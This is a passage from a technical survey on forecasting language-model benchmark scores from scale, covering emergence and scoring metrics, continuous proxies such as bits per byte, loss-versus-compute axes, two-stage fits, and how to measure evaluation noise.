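In the most direct test of how the score shapes the curve, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to get the correct answer, the improvement became gradual. With more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models scored above zero under exact match.

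They then turned to BIG-bench. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This number would mean more alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use these two scores, since common scores will turn up often in any list. A stronger test took tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the shares $s_j$ of the options:

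$$\text{Brier} = (1 - s_{\text{correct}})^2 + \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} s_j^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a small change in the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers always makes a small change in the score. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this score, the jumps in performance disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to reconstruct images, and the reconstructions improved gradually with size. A jump appeared when they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff.

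In their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, the answer 2724 counts as only one token away, though it is off by 7,000. They also note that the plot of the test with extra problems has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Finally, they think the statistical cutoff for emergence was too strict, because it requires the overall change in a score to be more than 100 times the median change from one model to the next. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, that ratio is only 8.5.

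Partial credit does not always smooth the curve. Wei and colleagues tried every score that BIG-bench offers on three written-answer tasks, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for overlap with a reference text, and saw the jump under all of them. Simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo weaken this evidence by showing that BLEU and one version of ROUGE themselves change sharply with small changes in the error per token. But the simulations do not cover BLEURT, which also jumped.

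A rough calculation suggests how much of a jump the score can explain. Berti and colleagues cite accuracies on three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If accuracy $Q$ is $e^{-L\ell}$, then $-\ln Q$ is the total loss on the answer, which is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for the three models. These values fall roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.8 between the first two models and 0.9 between the last two. The loss does not jump, which supports the mirage argument. But it falls far faster than the loss on ordinary text, which has an exponent of 0.35 for model size in the first section's fit, so a forecaster who knew only the ordinary loss curve would still have badly underestimated the gain in accuracy.

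Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim that some reported emergent abilities come from the analysis, but they do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) document some jumps that remain under a continuous score, which a later section covers.

Making a curve smooth does not necessarily make it predictable. The Brier score removes the jump when a question flips between wrong and right, but like accuracy, it depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong options, so a forecaster still has to predict that spread. If the correct answer has a share of 0.4, the Brier score is 0.48 when the other three options have 0.2 each and 0.72 when one of them has the remaining 0.6. In the study of five model families, switching from the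 share to the Brier score did nothing to restore the correlation with compute.

### Choosing among the scores

Smoother scores are usually easier to forecast, but they measure something further from what users of a model care about.

| Score | Gain in smoothness | Loss in relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | None; it changes in steps as questions flip | None, if the aim is to forecast accuracy |
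| Share among the options | No steps, but wrong options still disturb it | Small; between 0.25 and 0.5 on four options it does not settle who wins |
| Probability of the correct answer | High; wrong options drop out | Can rise while accuracy stays flat |
| Bits per byte | High; also comparable across answers of different lengths | Same, and on written answers it rewards one particular wording |
| Statistics over expert solutions | High; each solution contributes many tokens | Following a good solution is easier than producing one |

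Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the number of bytes in the answer. If a model assigns a probability of 1/16 to the four-byte answer "iron", the score is $4/4 = 1$. Lower scores are better. The measure also works for written answers, because it is computed from the probability of the reference answer and the model does not have to write anything.

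Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared bits per byte with the usual score (accuracy, exact match or pass rate) on 30 benchmarks. They forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from models of up to a billion parameters. They also checked how often 150-million-parameter models ranked pairs of training corpora in the same order as billion-parameter models did. Chance agreement would be 50%. The table gives a selection of the results, with the usual score first and bits per byte second.

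| Benchmark | Forecast error, usual → bits per byte | Pairs in the right order, usual → bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% → 2.1% | 83% → 95% |
| MBPP (code) | 23.6% → 1.0% | 68% → 95% |
| Minerva MATH | 11.9% → 1.9% | 51% → 90% |
| PIQA | 0.5% → 1.3% | 73% → 73% |
| Jeopardy | 3.5% → 18.6% | 82% → 83% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 7.6% → 27.8% | 60% → 62% |

Bits per byte had a lower forecast error than the usual score on 73% of the 30 benchmarks and ordered the corpora better on 90%. The largest gains were on mathematics and code, where small models almost never produce a correct answer, so the usual score is close to zero. On Jeopardy and SQuAD, however, the forecasts became several times worse.

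These figures show that bits per byte is easier to forecast than accuracy, but not that it forecasts accuracy, because Heineman and colleagues rank both the small and the large models by the same score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the harder test of ranking small models by a continuous score and large ones by the usual score. With the probability of the correct answer as the small-scale score, they ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly on two code benchmarks where accuracy had been useless. On two mathematics benchmarks, the result was close to guessing and rose above 80% only when they also ranked the large models by probability. Using the same score at both scales probably explains the high figure of 90% for Minerva MATH in the table.

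Which score is the best guide also depends on how close the small models are to the target. On five of the ten multiple-choice tasks in Magnusson and colleagues' study, the probability of the correct answer was the better guide at small scales, but accuracy and continuous scores that take the wrong options into account tended to overtake it in the last tenfold of compute before the target. The total probability of all the options did as well at small scales as the probability of the correct one, even though it doesn't show whether the model can tell right options from wrong ones. This total may mainly reflect whether the training text covered the subject, which helps in choosing a training corpus but gives little reason to expect a particular accuracy.

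A sensible compromise is to use a continuous score while models are near chance and accuracy once they are clearly above it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, does this by using bits per byte for small experiments and the usual scores for larger models. Tests on 25 small models and 70 published ones had first confirmed that each set of scores could distinguish models in its own range.

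In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to find scores that change as smoothly as a probability but are closer to the task. They run the candidate model over an expert solution, written by a person or a strong model, and record statistics at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top few guesses, how high it ranked and how uncertain the model was. Combining ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 possible scores, called proxy metrics. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the previous steps, so these scores can improve while accuracy is still at chance.

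Patel and colleagues tested the proxies as forecasting tools on saved copies of a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. They chose the proxy for each benchmark using only the early part of the run. The proxy-based forecasts had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

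Results on individual benchmarks varied considerably around the average. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on five benchmarks, and either loss or compute beat it on the other five. Its error on HellaSwag was 0.3 points, against 9.4 for loss, but it missed by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, where the compute curve was almost exactly right. The 18-fold extrapolation was also small compared with those Bhagia and colleagues attempted with their model ladder, and it was made within one training run instead of across model sizes. Patel and colleagues did not test accuracy forecasts on hard reasoning problems, where small models' accuracy is least informative and a good proxy would be most useful.

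## Plotting against compute or against loss

A downstream curve also depends on its horizontal axis, for which developers usually choose pretraining compute or loss. The same scores can look clean against one and scattered against the other. Developers pay for compute and know it in advance, while they learn the loss only after training. But loss reflects much of what makes models with the same compute differ.

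### What the compute axis leaves out

Two models trained with the same compute can reach different losses. The 10-billion-parameter model in the first section's loss table saw 200 billion tokens and reached a loss of 2.13. A model with 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes the same $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, but the same formula gives it a loss of 2.24. A model trained at 20 tokens per parameter would reach 2.24 with about a fifth of that compute, so a compute axis places the small model about five times too far to the right. Developers choose to train such models because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

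Gadre and colleagues worked out how this affects a whole plot. Let $M = D/N$ be the number of tokens per parameter. Since $C = 6ND$, it follows that $N = \sqrt{C/6M}$ and $D = \sqrt{CM/6}$. Substituting these into the loss formula, and assuming that the exponents for parameters and data are equal, gives

$$L = E + \left(pM^{\eta} + qM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is half the shared exponent, and $p$ and $q$ are constants. For any fixed $M$, the loss above the floor is a power law in compute. Different values of $M$ give parallel lines on logarithmic axes. Gadre and colleagues saw these parallel lines for ratios from 20 to 640, while models with only 5 tokens per parameter fell off the trend. A set of models with mixed ratios is spread over several lines, and its scores look noisy against compute even if each line is perfectly regular.

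The most extreme case is a sweep in which developers hold compute fixed and vary the model size. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports 81 such runs, at seven compute budgets, in the Delphi suite, a set of open models discussed below. Plotted against compute, the models form seven vertical columns, and no trend can be seen within a column. Plotted against loss, the models in each column spread out horizontally, and if accuracy depends on loss, the columns merge into a curve.

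Plotting scores against loss helps only if models with equal loss get similar scores, which they tend to do if they were trained on the same data. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found this for models of different sizes trained on different amounts of one corpus, and Gadre and colleagues state the same condition for their forecasts of average error.

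### The two-stage fit

A model that has not been trained yet has no measured loss, so forecasters fit two curves to predict its benchmark score. The first predicts loss from the planned compute, or from the planned parameters and tokens, and the second predicts the score from that loss.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the second curve with an exponential form that was later reused in the census of 46 tasks. It gives the error rate as $\epsilon - k e^{-\gamma L}$. Exact match is the special case with $\epsilon = 1$, $k = 1$ and $\gamma = n$, because an answer of $n$ tokens, each with average loss $L$, is wrong with probability $1 - e^{-nL}$. Gadre and colleagues left all three constants free because they were fitting an average over many kinds of task.

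Fitting the loss-to-error curve took more compute than fitting the loss curve. Five small models, trained with $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs in total, were enough for the loss curve. It predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, even though that run took 300 times as much compute as the five together. For the loss-to-error curve, Gadre and colleagues added a sixth, larger model, which raised the total to $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. The chained forecast of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's average error over 17 tasks was off by 3.6%. The second section tabulates the errors of the chained forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

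Bhagia and colleagues designed their model ladder for single tasks, and replaced the validation loss with the loss on the task's own correct answers. Their first step fits the usual formula in $N$ and $D$ to that answer loss. The second step is a sigmoid:

$$Q = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy of very poor models, $a$ is the height of the rise, $L_0$ is the loss at its midpoint and $k$ sets the steepness. On four of eight multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both target models came within 2 percentage points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, and these tasks often had scores that fluctuated more. Using fewer ladder models tended to make the forecasts worse.

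In 2024, Meta used the same two steps to forecast the ARC-Challenge accuracy of the largest Llama 3 model. Its small scaling runs used up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and the target model took almost 4,000 times as much compute. Meta added older Llama 2 models to the second fit to cover the upper part of the sigmoid. The forecast was only slightly too low, but one good forecast on one benchmark is weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

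More recently, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted an answer-loss curve and a sigmoid for each of 17 tasks, averaged the predicted accuracies, and rescaled the result to match CORE, a broader average score. For a model left out of every fit, this method predicted a score of 0.3837. The actual score was 0.3865, so the error was about twice the standard deviation across repeated evaluations of that model (0.0015).

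In a chained forecast, an error in the first step carries over into the second, and how much it matters depends on where the target model lies on the curve. For a sigmoid running from 0 to 1, a small error $\delta$ in the loss shifts the predicted accuracy by roughly

$$k\,Q(1-Q)\,\delta$$

Suppose accuracy climbs from 12% to 88% while loss falls by 0.4, which corresponds to $k \approx 10$. An error of 0.02 in the loss then moves the accuracy forecast by 5 points at the midpoint, but by only 0.4 points where accuracy is 2%. A loss forecast with a small percentage error can therefore still give a poor accuracy forecast for a task in the middle of its climb. The section on fitting curves discusses whether two fits work better than a single fit from compute to accuracy.

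### When equal loss does not mean equal scores

The loss axis is unreliable when the models were trained on different text. A model trained partly on code will predict code better than one trained only on web pages, regardless of how either scores on a common-sense test. Its position on the horizontal axis therefore depends on which validation text the developer picked.

Lourie and colleagues showed that this choice can reverse a conclusion. On HellaSwag and on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the validation text changed which training corpus looked better. The models and their task scores stayed the same. An invented example shows how this can happen:

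| Training corpus | Loss on web text | Loss on code | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages only | 2.6 | 1.8 | 50% |
| Web pages and code | 2.7 | 1.1 | 50% |

The mixed corpus looks better when scores are plotted against loss on web text, because its model reaches 50% at a higher loss, and the web-only corpus looks better against loss on code for the same reason. Neither plot shows which corpus a developer should buy compute for, but a comparison at equal compute does, and it requires no validation text.

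Even with one training corpus, losses on different texts can fall at different rates. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), models trained with $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs improved unevenly across knowledge domains as compute increased. The choice of text can also make the first stage of the fit unreliable. When Gadre and colleagues trained models on C4, which consists of English web pages, their forecasts of loss on code were often far off. Loss on German text scaled reliably for the same models, which would have been hard to guess beforehand.

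Tokenizers cause a simpler problem. If one tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict. A loss of 2.5 nats per token at four bytes per token equals 0.90 bits per byte, while a loss of 2.9 nats at five bytes per token equals 0.84. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Measuring loss in bits per byte removes this problem but doesn't correct for differences in training data.

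These differences add up when the models come from many sources. Patel, summarizing the work on proxy metrics, reports that ranking a mixed pool of models by cross-entropy loss gave an average rank correlation of 0.36 with their true order on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.81 for a ranking built on the proxies. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got a similar result on a harder version of the problem, with seven models that all scored close to zero. They ranked the models by their loss on worked solutions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the true order was 0.33 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The true scores differed by less than 2 percentage points on each test, so the models would have been hard to rank by any method.

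Averaging loss over tokens also hides changes in the losses of individual tokens, as Hu and colleagues point out. Two models can have the same average loss but score differently on a test of facts, because one predicts common phrases slightly better and the other predicts facts better. Loss measured on the task's own answers is more relevant to the task, but it too can fall without any gain in accuracy, as it did for the smaller LaMDA models.

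### The Delphi forecasts

Delphi, a suite of language models that the Marin project developed in the open, is a good test of both stages because Marin published a forecast before the largest run finished. All Delphi models follow one recipe, which sets the model size and training settings for each compute budget. The largest has 25 billion parameters and took $10^{23}$ FLOPs to train. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was based on models trained with about 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of that run's final loss.

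That figure is for one run. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the Delphi team's average error over all seven held-out runs was 0.018, measured in loss averaged over varied texts. That error would be 0.7% of a loss of 2.5. A standard formula in parameters and tokens, fitted to the 81 small runs, had an average error of 0.149. On the illustrative sigmoid above, a loss error of 0.018 at the midpoint shifts accuracy by about 4 points, and an error of 0.149 shifts it by more than 30.

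Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The second stage was harder because Delphi models score near chance on such tests below roughly $10^{21}$ FLOPs, so there would have been only flat data for fitting a curve from loss to accuracy. Marin therefore first predicts a continuous score from compute, using log-probabilities for multiple choice and bits per byte for written answers. It then converts this score to accuracy with a sigmoid fitted to outside models, some of them strong enough to cover the rise in accuracy.

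*About Delphi* describes the three downstream forecasts but doesn't report how accurate they were. The best available check is a reconstruction by van Adrichem and colleagues for GSM8K, on which the largest Delphi model scores about 26%. Their measurements of bits per byte differed from Marin's by less than 1% on average. When they fitted both steps to the smaller Delphi models alone, the forecast was practically zero at every scale and was off by 16 to 24 points.

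They then added the eleven outside models that Marin had used. The sigmoid now fitted well, but the forecasts were still poor when many of the larger Delphi models were held out, because the first step had predicted bits per byte slightly wrong. The largest model lies close to the steepest part of the sigmoid, where the formula for carried-over errors gives the largest shifts. These errors belong to the reconstruction, and Marin's own forecasts may have been better. (Van Adrichem and colleagues propose giving small models hints instead, an idea that belongs with the treatment of flat curves.)

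Using outside models also brings back the problem of unequal training data. If the outside models were trained on more mathematics, they may score higher than a Delphi model with the same bits per byte, which would make the forecast too high. The method also needs models that already outperform the one being planned, which a developer building the world's strongest model does not have.

### Models from many developers

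Most published scores come from models trained with different recipes. Developers often keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether equal loss should mean equal scores. Many models are also available only through a service that does not report loss. Training compute, however, is often known, at least as an estimate.

Averages over many tasks still follow compute fairly well in such collections. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found an S-shaped relation between scale and overall performance on BIG-bench and MMLU, across several architectures. Performance on single tasks was less predictable, though forecasts from compute were still more accurate than simply predicting each task's average.

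Individual models can lie far from such a curve for reasons unrelated to compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates some of these reasons for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by converting each accuracy to a logit, $\ln(Q/(1-Q))$, and estimating how it depends on compute, developer and release period together. At the same compute and in the same period, Alibaba's Qwen models had a logit 0.67 higher than the reference group of developers, which is enough to raise a score from 40% to 57%.

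Among major developers, the estimated effect of compute was also less than half as large for models above the median compute as for those below it. If scores followed a logistic curve from 0 to 1, the slope in logits would have been the same in both halves. Pooling can also overstate the effect of compute. If newer models use both more compute and better data, the gains from better data will look like gains from compute.

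Observational scaling laws, introduced in 2024, get around the missing loss by using other benchmarks as the horizontal axis. They start from the models' scores on standard benchmarks and extract a few underlying capability measures. Suppose a single measure $S$ is enough. For a model in family $f$, the method assumes

$$S = u_f + v_f \log C, \qquad \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} = c + wS$$

The constants $u_f$ and $v_f$ differ between families because some developers use compute more efficiently than others. All families share the constants $c$ and $w$, so their data can be combined to estimate the second relation, even if each family has only a few models. Within families, some of the capability measures followed log compute with an $R^2$ above 0.9. The shared second relation is the weak point, because a family tuned for the standard benchmarks but not for the target task will have a high $S$ and a lower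 $Q$ than the relation predicts.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* keeps compute on the axis but describes the best scores attained at each level of compute instead of typical scores. The data are about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and more than 2,000 newly tested ones. Nearly all of these models had further training after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. For each of six benchmarks, the fitted curve is a sigmoid in $z = \log_{10} C$ that should have 98% of the models below it. To achieve this, the fit penalizes a model one point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model one point below.

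Such a curve can be regular even if the models beneath it are scattered. We can write a model's score as $Y = f(z) - S$, where $f(z)$ is the best score possible with its compute and $S \geq 0$ is now the shortfall from an imperfect recipe. At each level of compute, the average score then depends on the whole mix of recipes in use, while the upper quantile depends only on the best few percent. The next table uses invented numbers, with well-made models falling 2 points short of the best possible score and the others falling 20 points short.

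| Compute (FLOPs) | Best possible score | Share of well-made models | Average score | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | 50 | 50% | 39 | 48 |
| $10^{24}$ | 55 | 10% | 37 | 53 |

The average falls as compute grows, which looks like inverse scaling, while the upper curve rises by the full 5 points. Similarly, in real data, models that had only been pretrained often scored lower than others with less compute, but the upper edge of the further-trained models rose much more consistently. The pretrained models were close to that edge on MMLU-Pro but far below it on hard mathematics problems and instruction following. Much of the difference between models on those last two tasks therefore comes from further training, which the compute axis doesn't count.

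To test whether the curves hold over time, the study fitted them to models from one period and checked them on models released in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, the curve kept moving up, so a forecast based on older models would have been too low.

This is a fairly mild test, however. A horizontal line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. The sigmoid was about 21% better than the line on the fitting penalty itself. All the checks stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. They support using the curve to judge what a good team could achieve with a compute budget in that range, but they do not test extrapolation to a larger one. There are also few models at the highest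 compute levels, and the 98th percentile of 20 models is roughly the score of the best one.

### Choosing the axis

The choice depends mainly on what the models have in common. Where loss is the recommended axis in the table below, forecasting an untrained model also requires the first stage, from compute to loss. Plotting the scores both ways is useful, with the points colored by training corpus and by tokens per parameter. If the points form separate lines by color, the axis omits a variable that affects the scores, and more models or longer tests will not fix that.

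| What is known about the models | Horizontal axis |
|---|---|
| One recipe, one corpus, constant tokens per parameter | Compute |
| One corpus, but tokens per parameter vary | Loss on one fixed validation text, or on the task's correct answers |
| Different corpora, and the question is which is better | Compute, with a separate curve for each corpus |
| One recipe, but all scores near chance | Loss on the correct answers, with outside models for the step to accuracy |
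| Several developers, a few models each | Scores on other benchmarks |
| Hundreds of models with unknown recipes | Log compute, with a curve for the upper quantile |

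## Measuring noise before judging a trend

After choosing the score and the axis, a forecaster still needs to know how far each point might move if someone repeated the measurement. A 3-point dip means little on a test whose scores vary by 3 points between repeated runs, but it needs an explanation if they vary by only 0.3 points. It is best to add error bars before fitting a curve, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss any point that doesn't fit as noise.

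### A finite set of questions

Some of the noise comes from the test itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that its makers could have drawn on. If a model would get a fraction $p$ of the pool right, its score on $n$ independent questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 25% accuracy, the chance level with four options, the standard error of a score is 4.3 percentage points for 100 questions, 1.4 for 1,000 and 0.4 for 10,000. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a model that guesses at random on a 100-question test can easily score anything from 17% to 33%.

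The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of the questions about it. Miller got a standard error 3.05 times as large after allowing for the grouping, which makes DROP about as precise as a test with 1,030 independent questions. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that makes this correction.

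The formula already covers luck in the model's answers. A model that writes its answers out usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If $x$ is its chance of getting a particular question right, the variance per question has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[x(1-x)]$$

The first part of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the second from the luck of a single attempt. Averaging $K$ attempts at each question divides the second part by $K$ and does not change the first. In Miller's example, $x$, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6. Four attempts halve the total variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it. Making the model always choose its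 most probable token also removes the second part, but Miller advises against it. On a two-option test, it turns every $x$ into 0 or 1, which triples the first part in this example.

### Errors that all the models share

The standard error above describes how much a score would change with a new set of questions. But the models on a scaling curve nearly always answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that repeated runs on one test therefore cannot reveal this error.

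For the same reason, the error shifts points relative to each other much less than it shifts them all up or down. Suppose a larger model correctly answers every question that a smaller one does, plus a further fraction $d$ of the $n$ questions. The standard error of the gain is then $\sqrt{d(1-d)/n}$. For a gain from 50% to 60% on 1,000 questions, that is 0.9 points, while treating the two scores as independent would give 2.2. In practice, larger models also miss some questions that smaller ones get right, so the true standard error is somewhat above 0.9 points.

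Wang calculates that two typical models scoring near 50% on HumanEval must differ by more than about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant, if someone compares only the two scores. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Training runs, checkpoints and prompts

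Training one recipe twice with different random seeds gives two different models. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial parameter values, and tested them at 21 points during training. The table compares the typical standard deviation between the ten models with the standard error from the finite set of questions, calculated from their reported 95% intervals. All figures except the number of questions are in percentage points.

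| Test | Questions | Standard error from questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 4.23 | 2.15 | 4.75 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.03 | 1.11 | 2.31 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| MMLU, lettered | 14,042 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

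Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed noise is generally well below the 95% interval, but that interval extends almost two standard errors to each side. Seed noise exceeds one standard error in five of their 14 rows, including lettered MMLU, where all ten models stayed close to chance. If the models had guessed independently on every question, their scores on it would have differed by only 0.37 points. The extra variation may arise because the score of a model that favors one letter depends on how often that letter is correct.

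Seed noise varies a lot between studies. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag was fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (2025), with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. For fine-tuned models, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that variation between runs is roughly twice the error from the test's limited size. Forecasters should therefore measure seed noise on their own training recipe and test, at least at the smallest model sizes, where repeated runs take little compute.

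Estimating noise from checkpoints saved near the end of a single run takes less compute than repeating the run. Within the last 30 checkpoints of one billion-parameter model, Heineman and colleagues saw ARC-Challenge accuracy range over 1.7 points. They also trained 20 more models of that size, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated closely with both kinds of seed noise, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86. Checkpoint noise is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but it may well be smaller than seed noise because late checkpoints share nearly all of their training.

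Prompt format is different because the forecaster chooses it. In the table, switching MMLU from lettered to cloze questions cuts seed noise by more than half. The switch also raised the rank correlation between score and training time from 0.09 to 0.95. But Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and it suddenly improved on the lettered version at about 800 billion tokens. From then on, it scored higher on that version than on the cloze version. The format that is less noisy for small models can therefore understate what large models can do.

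*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* tries a compromise between the usual lettered format and cloze for MMLU. The prompt lists the lettered options, and the scorer compares the probabilities of each letter together with its full answer. Scale accounted for 61% of the variation in loss under this format, compared with 28% for the lettered format and 68% for cloze. The best accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 82.0% for the lettered format and 57.7% for cloze. Once the format is chosen, rerunning the test with several equally reasonable wordings gives a standard deviation for the remaining noise.

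### Adding the variances

Independent sources of noise combine by adding their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{questions}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{checkpoint}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}$$

Suppose a model scores 25% on a 1,000-question test. The choice of questions contributes 1.4 points of noise and, for illustration, seeds contribute 0.8 and prompt wording 0.5, with checkpoint noise already averaged away. Added in quadrature, these come to 1.7 points. Removing the prompt noise would lower the total by less than 0.1, so it is better to work on the largest source first.

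This sum can count some noise twice. The question term already includes the luck of a single attempt and answers that flip independently from one seed to the next. Checkpoint noise also enters the spread between seeds unless someone averages it out. The total therefore tends to be slightly too high, a fairly harmless error.

An error bar for predicting a score on new questions should include every noise term. For judging how far points should scatter around a curve on one fixed test, the noise between repeated runs is a better starting point, because the noise from the choice of questions mostly drops out.

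### Signal and noise in 30 benchmarks

An error bar of 1 point is small if models differ by 20 points and large if they differ by 2. Heineman and colleagues built this comparison into a ratio and studied it with 465 models of 14 sizes on 30 benchmarks. For models trained with similar compute, they define

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{mean score}}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation over final checkpoints}}{\text{mean score}}$$

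If 25 models score between 40% and 46% with a mean of 43%, the signal is 6/43, or 0.14. If one model's last checkpoints vary around 43% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the noise is 0.5/43, or 0.012. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 12. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked pairs of training corpora in the same order as billion-parameter models did. Signal or noise alone predicted this agreement poorly.

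Noise alone correlated with forecast error. Heineman and colleagues compared each benchmark's forecast error for their 13-billion-parameter target model with the noise over that model's last 30 checkpoints. The correlation was 0.65, so noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error. But both quantities are relative to the benchmark's score, so low-scoring benchmarks tend to have high values for both, which probably explains part of the correlation.

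Noise in the target's score also limits how much a single check of a forecast can show. If the score moves by 2% from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast error of only 0.5% is partly due to luck.

A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio can change a lot with model size. On SocialIQA, it fell from 8.7 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion, as the scores of good models moved closer together. On a 500-problem version of Minerva MATH, it rose from 0.9 to 4.5 between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A noise estimate from the smallest models in a scaling study may therefore be wrong for the largest.

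Heineman and colleagues then tried to improve the ratio in three ways. The simplest was to replace each small model's final score with the average over its last few checkpoints. With scores measured in bits per byte, this reduced the forecast error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K and from 4.1% to 2.5% on BoolQ. It stayed at 8.4% on ARC-Challenge, which suggests the error there came from something else, such as the shape of the fitted curve.

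Dropping noisy parts of a test also helped. A version of MMLU with only the 16 subjects that had the highest ratios ranked training corpora more reliably than the full set of 57, by 2.6 percentage points. Some of the discarded subjects may be noisy because they are badly made. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected there by chance, so the evidence is suggestive at best. A shorter MMLU also covers less knowledge, which matters if the aim is to forecast the full score.

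The third change was switching from accuracy or pass rates to bits per byte, which raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the code benchmark MBPP. A table in an earlier section shows how this switch affects forecasts.

The benefit of adding questions shrank on some benchmarks after about 1,000, and a 300-question sample of ARC-Easy had less checkpoint noise than a machine-written test with over 30,000. This fits the earlier point that a longer test helps little when the answers to many questions flip together between checkpoints.

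### Poorly tuned small models

Repeated runs cannot reveal a bad learning rate, because every repeat uses the same one. Poor tuning also biases the loss in only one direction, raising it above the lowest value that the model's size and data allow.

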